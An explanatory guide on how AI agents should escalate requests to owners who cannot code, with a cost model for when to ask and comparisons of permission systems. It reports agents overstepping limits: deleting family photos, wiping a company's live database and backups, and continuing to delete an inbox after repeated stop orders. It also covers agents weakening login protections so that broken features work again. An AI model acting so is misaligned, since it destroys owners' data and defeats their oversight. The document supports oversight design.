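# How AI agents should escalate to owners who cannot do the technical work

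## Owners, agents and escalations

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as email, files, payments or code. An agent can log in and change someone's flight, for example, where a chatbot would explain how to do it. Agents often stop and turn to the person they work for because they lack a fact, need permission or cannot do the next step alone. An engineer can usually handle these requests, but a shopkeeper whose agent asks whether to roll back a database migration would have to guess.

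The difficulty is fairly recent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineers were the first people to use agents at scale, and that software engineering still made up nearly half of the agent actions sampled from outside developers' use of Anthropic's Claude models. But people who have never written code can now also use agents to handle their mail, travel and shopping. An agent that questions these people as it would question a programmer will ask many questions they cannot answer.

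### Between the instruction and the result

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. In its example, an employee asks for help with receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the expense through the company's system, but the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap amount, so it pauses and asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the employee says yes, it reads the policy, revises its plan and continues.

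That pause could have had two causes. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the tools it can use, the environment it runs in, and the "harness", meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. The model may stop because it is unsure, or the harness may contain a rule, such as never to submit an expense without confirmation, that makes the agent stop however sure it is.

Designers write such rules down quite explicitly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to building agents, gives one as a formula:

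escalate if *p* < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > *B*

Here *p* is the estimated chance of success, τ is the lowest chance the designers accept, and *B* is the sum the agent may spend without asking. The rule is sensible, but none of its terms describes the person who will receive the question, so it triggers in the same way for a database engineer and a florist.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, lists two alternatives to asking before acting. The agent can act and show its results for inspection before they become final, or it can run alone and halt only at signs of risk, such as sensitive data. Harder work also brings more questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

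### The person the agent works for

An agent's owner is the person it works for, who controls its accounts and bears the consequences of its actions. She may be a shopkeeper with a website that an agent built, a founder who sells software but cannot code, or someone whose agent answers her mail and books her trips. She does not always bear the consequences alone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the person who delegates, the person harmed and the person who must repair the damage are often different people.

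Owners without engineering skills can still contribute other expertise. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a professor of primary school studies had an AI tool build an app for managing school trips. ("Vibe coding" means getting software by describing it in conversation.) Working entirely in Romanian, she helped write the specification, tested the app and had its bugs corrected. The tool made significant mistakes along the way. She contributed knowledge of school trips that the tool lacked, and an owner's most useful answers tend to draw on this kind of knowledge.

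Owners who cannot read code are less able to help an agent that gets stuck. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a qualitative study of vibe coding, quotes the claim that it is "dramatically lowering the barrier for non-technical users", and also reports agents that keep repeating the same failed suggestion. A programmer can read the code and suggest another approach, but these owners can do little except ask the agent to try again.

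Much of the evidence about agents comes from programmers, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent that handled email, travel, purchases and private data. Their position is close to that of the owners discussed here, although they had no real money or messages at stake.

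"Owner" refers to the person who holds the accounts and who loses if things go wrong. It is clearer here than "operator" or "user", which can mislead because sources name the roles differently and one person can fill several of them. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, an "operator" is a company or individual that builds a product on Claude, and a "user" is whoever talks to it. OpenAI uses "developer" and "user", while *Externalization in LLM Agents* uses "human operator" for the person who checks what the agent does. A shopkeeper who puts a Claude-based assistant on her website is an operator, but she is a user when she gives an agent instructions herself.

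### Five kinds of escalation

An escalation is any point at which the agent stops work or contacts the owner because it needs something from her, even if only her attention. The five kinds of escalation require different things from her.

| Kind | What the agent wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question of fact | Something the owner knows | Is the shop open on Easter Monday? |
| Choice between outcomes | Her preference | The cheap flight lands at midnight, the expensive one at six. Which one? |
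| Permission | A yes or no to one specific action | May I send this invoice to the landlord? |
| Request to do something | A piece of work | Please sign the lease and upload it. |
| Notice | Her attention, with no reply needed | I moved Thursday's delivery to Friday. |

The boundaries matter in practice because a request for permission can leave out a choice. An agent might ask "May I upgrade the booking system?" when the upgrade could happen either tonight, which would close bookings, or next month, which would not. An owner who is asked only for a yes or no never learns that she had an alternative. A notice can also become a request for permission. If the agent announces something it is about to do and the owner could still stop it, her silence works as consent, even if she hasn't read the message.

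Asking an owner to do something carries a risk that asking her a question does not. She can say she doesn't know the answer to a question, but if she tries to edit a settings file because her agent told her to, she may break the thing she was trying to fix.

Anthropic published figures on why Claude Code stops, from a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between proposed approaches, in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, in 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and in 11% to get approval before acting. Approval is the smallest of these five groups, although designers have worked most visibly on permission. Permission can come from the owner for each action, from rules she sets beforehand, or from a second model that reviews the agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission*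 (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems for managing permissions.

Claude itself sorted the stops into groups, people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering, and the 11% probably leaves out most of the approval prompts that the harness produces by default in the middle of a turn. Even so, the two largest groups, 56% together, should worry anyone who designs for non-engineers. An owner can choose between outcomes, but she can choose between approaches, such as two methods of storing customer records, only if somebody first works out what each one would mean for her. Requests for diagnostic information are worse still, since she often has to run something and report what appeared on the screen.

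### What makes an escalation actionable

An escalation is actionable if the owner can understand it, has the knowledge or authority to answer it, and can answer it in time, and if her answer changes what the agent does. If any of these conditions is missing, the escalation is useless. An escalation is unanswerable if it asks for a judgement or work that she cannot supply, however hard she tries.

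Three of the four conditions have real cases, mostly from the 695 publicly documented incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed. These incidents can show that a failure happens, but not how often. Some cases don't include a proper request, so part of the discussion below is about what a request could have achieved.

**The owner has to understand the request.** A user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can manage files, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing until a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. The user had knowingly agreed to a clean-up, but not to deleting the photographs. More frequent prompts would not have helped if they had named commands instead of photographs. Yan describes the general problem as one of meaning, because people have to judge spending, publishing, deletion and access to private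 data, and the technical names of tools do not express those consequences.

**She has the knowledge or authority to answer it.** In the hotel charge example, suppose the agent had asked the employee whether the company should pay the amount above the cap. She would understand the question, but she couldn't authorize the payment because the cap is her employer's. If the agent had asked which version of the policy the expense system enforces, she would understand that question too, but she would have to guess the answer.

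**The owner can answer in time.** During a routine task, a coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor took roughly nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS. Even if the agent had sent a warning as it began, nobody could have read it, thought about it and replied before the data was gone. An agent therefore has to send its request before it acts, and wait for the reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that agents on long tasks pause, notify the person by email or chat, and resume on approval. This works as long as nothing expires during the pause.

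**The owner's answer has to change what the agent does.** An AI alignment director at Meta had told her agent to "confirm before acting", but it began mass-deleting her inbox anyway. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, and it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She understood what was happening, had the authority to stop it and reacted while there was still mail to save, but nothing forced the agent to obey her. Wang and colleagues conclude that a prohibition in a prompt is just one more request for the agent to weigh against others. Something outside the model therefore has to enforce an owner's refusal.

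Research on human oversight offers a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by a team from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power (she can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about her situation), self-control (she can decide and follow through) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) built on these conditions in its guidance for interface designers.

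Causal power corresponds to the requirement that an answer change what happens. In the 2024 paper, a choice without it is called a "pseudo-option", and a broken stop button is one example. Epistemic access covers both understanding a request and knowing enough to answer it. For owners, it seems better to treat these separately because they have different remedies. Plainer wording can help an owner understand a request, but she can't learn how databases fail in half a minute, however the request is worded. Self-control and fitting intentions describe the person more than the request. An owner normally wants her business to survive, so her intentions are rarely the problem. Inattention can be a problem, because people start to ignore repeated prompts.

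According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. Participants seemed to feel something similar in *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. If responsibility does require all three conditions, an agent that gets a yes from an owner who could not judge the matter has not passed the responsibility to her, though she may still have to pay for the damage.

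### An invented example: the bakery's ordering site

In a hypothetical case, a woman owns a bakery and takes orders through a website that an agent built and now maintains. She cannot read code. On Tuesday, her payment provider sends an email saying that on Friday it will retire the connection her site uses to take payments. After that, customers will be able to browse the site but not pay. The agent finds the replacement connection and writes most of the new code by itself, but it cannot finish without help, for three reasons.

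- **The login code.** The agent has to sign in to the bakery's account with the payment provider. The provider sends a six-digit code to the owner's phone, and the code expires after ten minutes.
- **The database change.** The new connection records payments in a different form, so the agent has to alter the database that holds the orders. If the change goes wrong, it could lose the pending orders, which customers have placed and the bakery has not yet filled.
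- **The hour of closure.** The agent can switch connections while the site stays open, in which case some customers may see their payments fail, or it can close the online shop for an hour.

An agent that writes as if to a programmer might ask in one message for the 2FA code for the provider's dashboard, approval for a schema migration on the orders table, and a decision on a maintenance window. An engineer could reply within a minute. The baker would not understand the technical terms in which she was being asked for an action, a permission and a choice between outcomes. She can read out a code if she has her phone with her. She has the authority to put the orders at risk, but she can't tell how likely the migration is to lose them. She knows more than the agent about when to close for an hour, because she knows that most of her weekend orders come in on Thursday evening.

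## Sorting requests by what the owner can supply

Plainer wording would have helped the baker with part of the agent's message. But before anyone rewords it, the designer needs to know which requests the baker could answer at all.

The first design step is therefore to list, before the agent starts, every point at which it might turn to the owner: each account it has to enter, each payment, each deletion, each choice its instructions leave open, and each fault it may hit. If the agent has already been running for a while, its past messages are a better source than the designer's guesses. Next to each entry, the designer notes what a person would need to answer it. "Approve the migration" requires both authority over the orders and an understanding of databases, so it becomes two entries. When a request looks impossible for a non-engineer, the owner can often answer part of it.

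### What an owner can supply

An owner can authorise actions that affect her money and data, provide logins and signatures, do physical tasks, contact other people, state her goals and preferences, check visible behaviour, and supply facts about her business or life.

Whether an owner can supply authority, identity, physical acts or contact depends on who and where she is, and technical training makes little difference. A bank, for example, accepts her signature but not the agent's. The studies of non-programmers described below did not measure whether owners can supply these things, but there is mostly little need to. Agents often ask for them, as Anthropic's figures on missing credentials showed.

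Designers can still misjudge these requests. They may class pasting a line into a settings page as a physical act, like plugging in a card reader, when it is a repair. It is also easy to overlook requests that involve contacting other people. An agent can read everything the payment provider has published about the Friday deadline and still not know whether the provider would give one small bakery another week, but the baker can phone and ask.

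There is some evidence that owners can supply goals and preferences. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* presents the professor's school-trips app, which she helped to specify, as proof that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help. But she is only one person, and she wasn't a typical beginner, since she had just completed an online course on Google's AI tools with a portfolio of more than 20 pieces of work.

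Programmers also ask for software mostly by describing results. Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation*, watched 16 graduate students and professional developers write 48 prompts for tools that generate whole programs. All but one of the prompts stated what the program should do. Only 11 gave guidance on how to build it, and participants tended to be less satisfied with the result when they included such guidance (a correlation of −0.37). These findings don't suggest that an owner who describes only the outcome is at a disadvantage, although the tools were old (one ran on GPT-3.5) and the participants could all program.

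She can also check visible behaviour, such as whether the page opens, the price is right and the confirmation email arrives. This kind of check is common among people who build software with AI. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting, 54 each of non-developers, novices and professionals. Asked whether they usually run the code once to see if it works, all three groups gave a median answer of 4 on a five-point agreement scale.

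The evidence is less clear on how much such a check proves. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that studies of end-user programmers, people who program only to get their own work done, disagree about checking data by eye. Some found that it caught errors, and others that it made people overconfident in wrong results. The favourable finding came from a study of 22 professional analysts, who presumably knew roughly what their data should look like. A baker knows her orders that well, but she doesn't know her database that well.

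The owner can supply facts about the business, such as which days the shop is shut, which customers pay on account, and what went wrong last Easter. But she may not think of them unless the agent asks.

### What she cannot be relied on to supply

The owner cannot meet requests to read a code change, judge a command before it runs, diagnose a fault or carry out a repair. She might at least be able to follow the code if it were explained plainly.

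Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested that hope under favorable conditions. They recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, all with a degree and none with professional experience in programming or data science. Each judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. A language model had written and run the code, and participants saw only a description of the methods and results, which the researchers had checked by hand and corrected where necessary. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 payment.

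They found real flaws, including technical ones. But many of the flaws were found by only one of the ten, and all ten missed some that could have caused a bad business decision.

Several of the errors they missed had nothing to do with code. One analysis meant to explain sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, and most of these marketing people did not notice. Another looked for ways to raise sales but never tried going beyond what the company had done in the past, for example by spending more on advertising than ever, and nobody objected.

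These people knew about holidays and would surely have mentioned Christmas if someone had asked them which weeks bring unusual sales, but they had trouble applying that knowledge to a description of a statistical method. An agent should therefore ask for facts directly. The baker will probably mention the street market that closes the bakery's road every June if asked "Which weeks are unusual for you?", but probably not if asked "Does this forecast look right?"

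Virk and Liu then tried to improve the explanations, with 18 new participants. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this rather obvious flaw when the text was divided into clear steps, compared with five of ten who read the original text. Only four of nine noticed it when each step also came with two alternative methods. But on half of the tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The effect of the alternatives is therefore unclear, especially with only nine people per new version.

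The code in these surveys came from Llama 3.1, which is now well out of date. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but the surveys measured whether people catch the mistakes a model does make. Virk and Liu also say that people might do better in their usual working environment. None of the participants had to judge a raw command, which would have given them much less usable information than those carefully edited descriptions.

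In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers agreed (median 4) that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the AI's code, compared with a median of 3 for novices and 2 for professionals. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to send another prompt instead of looking for the fault. They were the only group in which anyone said they never check the code before using it, while about 45% of professionals said they always check.

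Like the other two groups, the non-developers agreed that AI-written code can look correct and hide deeper problems, and all three groups rated its quality much alike. The answers are self-reports, so people may have described themselves too favorably. Group membership no longer predicted people's habits once the analysis accounted for how much they code without AI and how long and how heavily they have used AI tools. People who spent more hours coding without AI did more checking and less reprompting. If practice makes the difference, an agent can't make up for an owner's lack of it by writing a better request.

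Recorded sessions show how people debug without that practice. *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 videos of people building software by prompting, or talking about doing so, and in five of them the person had no formal training as a programmer. The title describes how debugging felt, with the coder sending a prompt and hoping for a better result. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) recounts from the same study that one of the non-professionals pasted 31 error messages in a row into the tool. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 informal sources such as blogs and forum posts, uses the term "vulnerable developers" for people who can build software but not debug it.

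An owner who pastes 31 error messages for the agent adds nothing that it could not get by reading them itself. The agent should not ask her to do this if it has access to the messages, and if it doesn't, it should ask once for access.

Professional developers, included here only for comparison, also have difficulty working with agents. In *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 developers use a coding agent on 33 open problems in projects to which they had already contributed. The developers solved about half. Those who worked in small steps did better than those who handed over the whole problem, but even the more successful ones had trouble trusting the agent's answers and debugging with it. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones would do better. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), a scientist who writes programs accepted a piece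 of generated code and noticed nothing odd about it until the interviewer asked.

Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, concluded from about 8.5 hours of recorded sessions that programming expertise is still necessary, and that people now use it to evaluate code quickly and decide when to take over by hand. They had considered comparing programmers with non-programmers, but everyone in their recordings had programming experience. Studies in this literature often lack non-programmers, so their findings about developers may not apply to owners.

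### From the means to the result

"Is this migration correct?" is a question about the means. The baker cares whether new orders come in and whether her existing orders are still there, and she can check both. So the agent can ask her to place a test order and confirm that it arrives, instead of asking her about the migration.

To convert a request in this way, the designer starts from the technical judgement and works out what the owner would lose if it were wrong. With the migration, new orders might fail to arrive, or pending orders might disappear. The designer then finds something the owner can do or look at that would turn out differently if the change had failed. She can place a test order to check that new orders arrive, but to check the pending orders she needs to compare the lists from before and after the change. The designer also decides what the agent will do with each answer.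 If the test order doesn't arrive, for example, the agent goes back to the old version without asking her why the order failed.

The owner should look for the order where she normally finds her orders. If the agent places the order, looks for it and reports that it arrived, her confirmation rests only on the agent's report. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) similarly argues that when an AI produces both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence.

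A test order placed after a change to the live database can show that something broke, but by then the pending orders may be gone. The agent should make the change on a copy first, and keep a backup that it has tested by restoring the orders from it.

None of the studies above compared questions about means with questions about results, so the support for this conversion is indirect. Several of Virk and Liu's participants found error statistics unconvincing and wanted to see graphs or the forecasts themselves. One chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results." The stepwise version also offers some support, because the flaw most people caught was that it gave one price instead of a range, which they could see without statistics.

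An agent can convert requests for a diagnosis in much the same way. Instead of asking the owner about the server log, it can ask what she saw on the screen and when the system last worked, though the wording takes some care.

### Where a correct-looking page misleads

The conversion fails most clearly for security. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by AI agents. They took a random sample of 200 that were live on the internet, searched them with AI auditing tools, and had two people review each suspected vulnerability. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of them of high or critical severity, and found at least one in 91% of the applications. The study does not establish how skilled the builders were, so the figures describe AI-built applications in general,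 not specifically those built by non-engineers.

An owner who relies on test orders can miss some of these holes. In one application, the agent left a note in the code to add the password check later and never did, so anyone who entered a registered user's email address could log in. An owner who tested the login with her own email and password would have seen it work. In another application, the login service was producing an error, and the agent bypassed it by adding a second login with a fixed name and password written into the code. Deng and colleagues trace 100 of the holes to repairs like this, which restore a function by weakening a protection, and they rate 77% of those holes high or critical in severity.

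An owner's check can even prompt such a repair. Suppose she reports that she can't log in, and the agent removes whatever was blocking her. When she confirms, accurately, that she can now log in, she approves the wrong fix.

She can catch some of this by trying things that ought to fail. Entering a wrong password would have revealed the flaw in the login page at once. She can also try to open a customer's order on a phone that isn't logged in. But in another case from the same audit, the agent had added a check to new functions but left 11 older ones without one. Someone has to send requests directly to the server to find those, and an owner has no reason to know this is possible.

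Owners can also make matters worse by specifying a method. In one project, the agent followed an instruction file that called for hiding a secret access key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character along by a place or two, and then publishing it with the code. If an owner suggests a method, the agent should ask what she wants it to achieve.

Small programs can also be unsafe. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined scripts for automating routine office tasks, which three AI platforms wrote from requests worded as a non-expert would word them. Every script had vulnerabilities, and a non-expert reading the code would not have seen them.

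Part of the remedy needs nothing from the owner. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had a coding assistant build six web applications twice, the second time with a section of security requirements added to the prompt. Confirmed flaws fell from 51 to 24, and none of the remaining flaws was of high or critical severity. The result is preliminary because he had each version generated only once, but a designer can add such a section by default with almost no effort. A reviewer is still needed, since only manual testing found the most severe flaw in the whole set.

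Slow data loss gets past a test order for a simpler reason: the baker checks only on the day of the change. If the new database drops the field where customers mention allergies, or the nightly backup stops, the test order still arrives. She finds out weeks later, perhaps when she needs the backup. Deng and colleagues looked only for security holes, so their audit doesn't show how common this is. A designer can at least extend the check by asking her to include an allergy note in the test order and to compare the month's orders with the payment provider's statement when it comes.

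One test order doesn't show what happens in rare cases, such as when two customers buy the last cake in the same second or the bank refuses a card halfway through. People who can program forget these cases too. In the sample that Eibl and colleagues collected, nine of the 48 prompts specified how to handle errors and three gave examples to test against. The baker probably knows more odd cases than she would think to list, so the agent can ask for the strangest orders she remembers from the past year and turn each one into a test. It would be a mistake to show her a list of tests and ask whether it is complete, because Virk and Liu found that people more often notice what is wrong in an explanation than what is missing from it.

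### The bakery's requests, sorted

The message to the baker contained three requests, which can be separated into five. Her approval would also seem to cover the safety of her customers' data, which the agent never raised.

| What is asked | What it requires | Can she supply it? | Converted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six-digit login code | Her identity, and her phone within ten minutes | Yes, if she has the phone with her | No conversion needed. The agent asks when she is free and only then requests the code. |
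| Permission to put the pending orders at risk | Authority over her data | Yes, once she knows what she could lose | Does she accept the risk, given that the agent has a backup it can restore? |
| Approval of the database change as correct | Reading code and judging a migration | No | She places a test order, finds it in her usual list, and compares the pending orders before and after. |
| A choice between closing the shop and switching while it is open | A preference | Yes | Would she rather lose an hour of orders or have some customers' payments fail? |
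| The hour of closure | A fact about her trade | Yes, better than the agent can | When do the fewest orders come in? |
| Safety of customers' data (implied, never asked) | Security expertise | No | Only a small part converts: she tries to open a customer's order without logging in. A qualified reviewer has to check the rest. |

The answers also affect one another. If Wednesday morning is quiet and she agrees to close then, she can place her test order while the old connection still works. If the order fails to arrive, the agent can switch back and has until the Thursday evening rush to find out why.

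## Deciding what to ask and what to settle in advance

The baker has the authority to put her pending orders at risk, but that alone doesn't mean the agent should ask her. A question interrupts her, and she may answer it wrongly. Going ahead without asking, or dropping the action, might be better for her.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the bakery's ordering site is running out of storage, and the agent wants to make room by deleting last year's orders. Nearly all of them are complete, but if one is for a wedding cake that a couple ordered 14 months ahead, deleting it would lose the bakery the sale. If the agent keeps the old orders, the baker pays for extra storage.

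Whether the agent should ask depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is harmful
- *L*, the loss if a harmful action runs
- *B*, the loss if the agent or the owner refuses a good action
- *c*, the cost of interrupting the owner
- *h*, the share of harmful requests that she refuses
- *f*, the share of good requests that she refuses

The expected loss is the average loss over many cases like this one.

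| What the agent does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Proceeds without asking | *pL* |
| Refuses, and drops the action | (1 − *p*)*B* |
| Asks the owner | *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c* |

The formula for asking adds up the owner's losses from two kinds of mistake and from being asked at all. If the action is harmful, she approves it with probability 1 − *h* and then loses *L*. If it is good, she rejects it with probability *f* and then loses *B*. She also loses *c* whatever she answers.

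Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance that an open order is among the old ones, the cake is worth $500, storage costs $20, and an interruption costs the baker 50 cents. Deleting the old orders then costs 0.02 × $500 = $10.00 on average, and keeping them costs 0.98 × $20 = $19.60, so an agent that couldn't ask should delete them. Asking makes sense only if it costs less than $10.00 on average, which depends on how well the baker can tell a harmful deletion from a good one.

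Nobody has measured *h* and *f* for bakers, so the rates here come from other people. In Yan's experiment, participants who approved every action refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task and 5.9% of those the task required. At these rates, asking costs $4.04 + $1.16 + $0.50 = $5.70, well below the $10 cost of proceeding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and that Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts. At those rates, asking costs $9.73 and saves only 27 cents. If the baker refused 5% of harmful requests and 5% of good ones, asking would cost $10.98, which is more than proceeding without asking her.

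These sums show how the comparison works and shouldn't set any real agent's policy. The prices are made up, and the rates come from studies of different people facing different risks. Even Anthropic's 13.6% and 3% describe different groups. A designer who can measure *h* and *f* for the agent's actual owners should use those numbers instead.

### Why the owner's discrimination matters

The owner's discrimination, *h* − *f*, is the share of harmful requests she refuses minus the share of legitimate requests she refuses. It is 1 if she never errs and 0 if she refuses harmful and legitimate requests at the same rate.

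With zero discrimination, asking is never the best option. Call the shared refusal rate *r*, so that *h* = *f* = *r*. The cost of asking becomes

(1 − *r*) × *pL* + *r* × (1 − *p*)*B* + *c*

which is a weighted average of the cost of proceeding and the cost of refusing, plus the interruption. An average can't be lower than the smaller of the two numbers in it. The agent might as well toss a weighted coin, which would at least save the 50 cents.

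A similar step gives a quick test for other owners. When proceeding is cheaper than refusing, asking saves *hpL* − *f*(1 − *p*)*B* − *c* compared with proceeding. Since (1 − *p*)*B* is at least as large as *pL* in this case, the saving can't exceed (*h* − *f*)*pL* − *c*. When refusing is cheaper, the same bound holds with (1 − *p*)*B* in place of *pL*. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the owner's discrimination (*h* − *f*), multiplied by the cost of the cheaper alternative, exceeds the cost of interrupting her. With the rates from Anthropic and a cheaper alternative that costs $10.00, that product is 0.106 × $10.00 = $1.06, so the agent shouldn't ask if the baker is icing a cake and would pay $2 to avoid an interruption.

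The table keeps the same prices and lets the risk vary.

| Owner | Discrimination | Cost of asking at *p* = 2% | Asking is cheapest when *p* lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1.00 | $0.50 | 0.1% and 97.5% |
| Rates from Yan | 0.54 | $5.70 | 0.6% and 8.3% |
| Rates from Anthropic | 0.11 | $9.73 | 1.6% and 4.2% |
| Refuses 5% of everything | 0 | $10.98 | Never |

The agent should act without asking when the risk is below each range, and refuse without asking when the risk is above it. The range narrows from both ends when the owner is poor at telling harmful actions from safe ones. If she misses most harm, asking her about small risks isn't worthwhile, and asking her about large risks is unsafe because she will probably say yes.

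Rules for escalation often assume that the human's answer will be right. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold for an agent that predicts a human's decision and either acts on the prediction or leaves the decision to the human. The agent should act when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*ᵥ, where *c*ₗ is the cost of the human's time and *c*ᵥ is the cost of an error. The human can't be wrong in this setting, because the right answer is whatever the human prefers. Under this rule, the baker's agent would ask whenever the risk of error exceeded $0.50/$500, or 0.1%. With the rates from Anthropic, the risk has to be sixteen times as high before asking is worthwhile.

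Reducing the possible loss often helps more than asking about it. Suppose the agent first saves a copy of the old orders, so that undoing a mistake costs only $50. Proceeding then costs $1.00 on average, while asking costs $2.06 even with the rates from Yan. An action that the agent can reliably undo seldom justifies an approval prompt.

The 50 cents for an interruption is the least certain number in the example. Participants in one of Yan's groups spent about nine seconds on each prompt, which is worth five cents at $20 an hour. But they were sitting at a screen waiting for the next prompt, while a baker has to leave her work, so interrupting her probably costs more.

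### Three ways to settle a permission

If the owner must approve each action, she can judge the actual case, but she has to be available every time. With automated review, a second model allows each action, blocks it or passes it to her. With standing rules, she decides in advance whether the agent may take a class of actions, such as purchases or deletions, without asking, only after asking, or never.

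Products usually combine rules set in advance with case-by-case decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's own rules apply first, except for permissions broad enough to allow almost any command. An automated reviewer then checks whether any actions not settled by those rules are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks an action, Claude tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

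Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would follow within a week or so. Owners who have never used a programming tool will therefore also have an automated reviewer, often without choosing one.

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems, published between 2024 and 2026, with five commercial agents. They looked for systems that demand little effort from the user, give each rule a precise formal meaning, and enforce the rules with ordinary code instead of a model's judgement. None of the 21 does all three. Twelve reduce the user's effort. Six of these accept rules in everyday language, and most of the others use the request or the situation to predict what the user would want. Only six of the 21 clearly let people change or withdraw a permission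 later, which is a serious gap for an owner who has to decide on permissions before she has seen the agent at work.

The commercial agents tended to either prompt users constantly or leave the decision to an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT in chat mode asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. They could not set any permissions in its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail freely. In Claude Cowork, they could not revoke access to a folder from within the app after granting it.

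The researchers also set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's developer console showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. A shopkeeper would never look there, so she would still believe that Claude asks her every time. The researchers tested these products in late May and early June 2026 without being able to see their internal workings, and some details have probably changed since.

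### What happened when non-engineers set the rules

Standing rules seem best for an owner who can't judge technical requests, because she can decide once, without interruption, whether an agent may spend her money. Yan tested standing rules against the other two methods.

The 113 participants, whom Yan recruited in the United States through a paid testing service in August 2026, supervised the simulated agent through one day of 18 actions: a morning of email and calendar tasks, a trip to the airport, and an evening of tidying up. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the task the agent had been given. The agent wanted to

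- call the airport to confirm the flight
- add $12 travel insurance
- permanently delete an old work timesheet
- read recent bank transactions
- post publicly that the user was travelling
- buy a $25 lounge pass
- read private messages.

All participants saw the same plain description of each action, with the amount, recipient or data involved, but the three groups gave permission differently. One group of 34 approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside these four kinds ran automatically.

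| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Participants who set their own standing rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment for the mix and order of actions, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approving each action remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions was high in all groups, at 94.1% with approval of each action and 96.9% with automated review. Among the participants Yan assigned at random, completion was slightly higher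 with standing rules than with either alternative. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over a single day.

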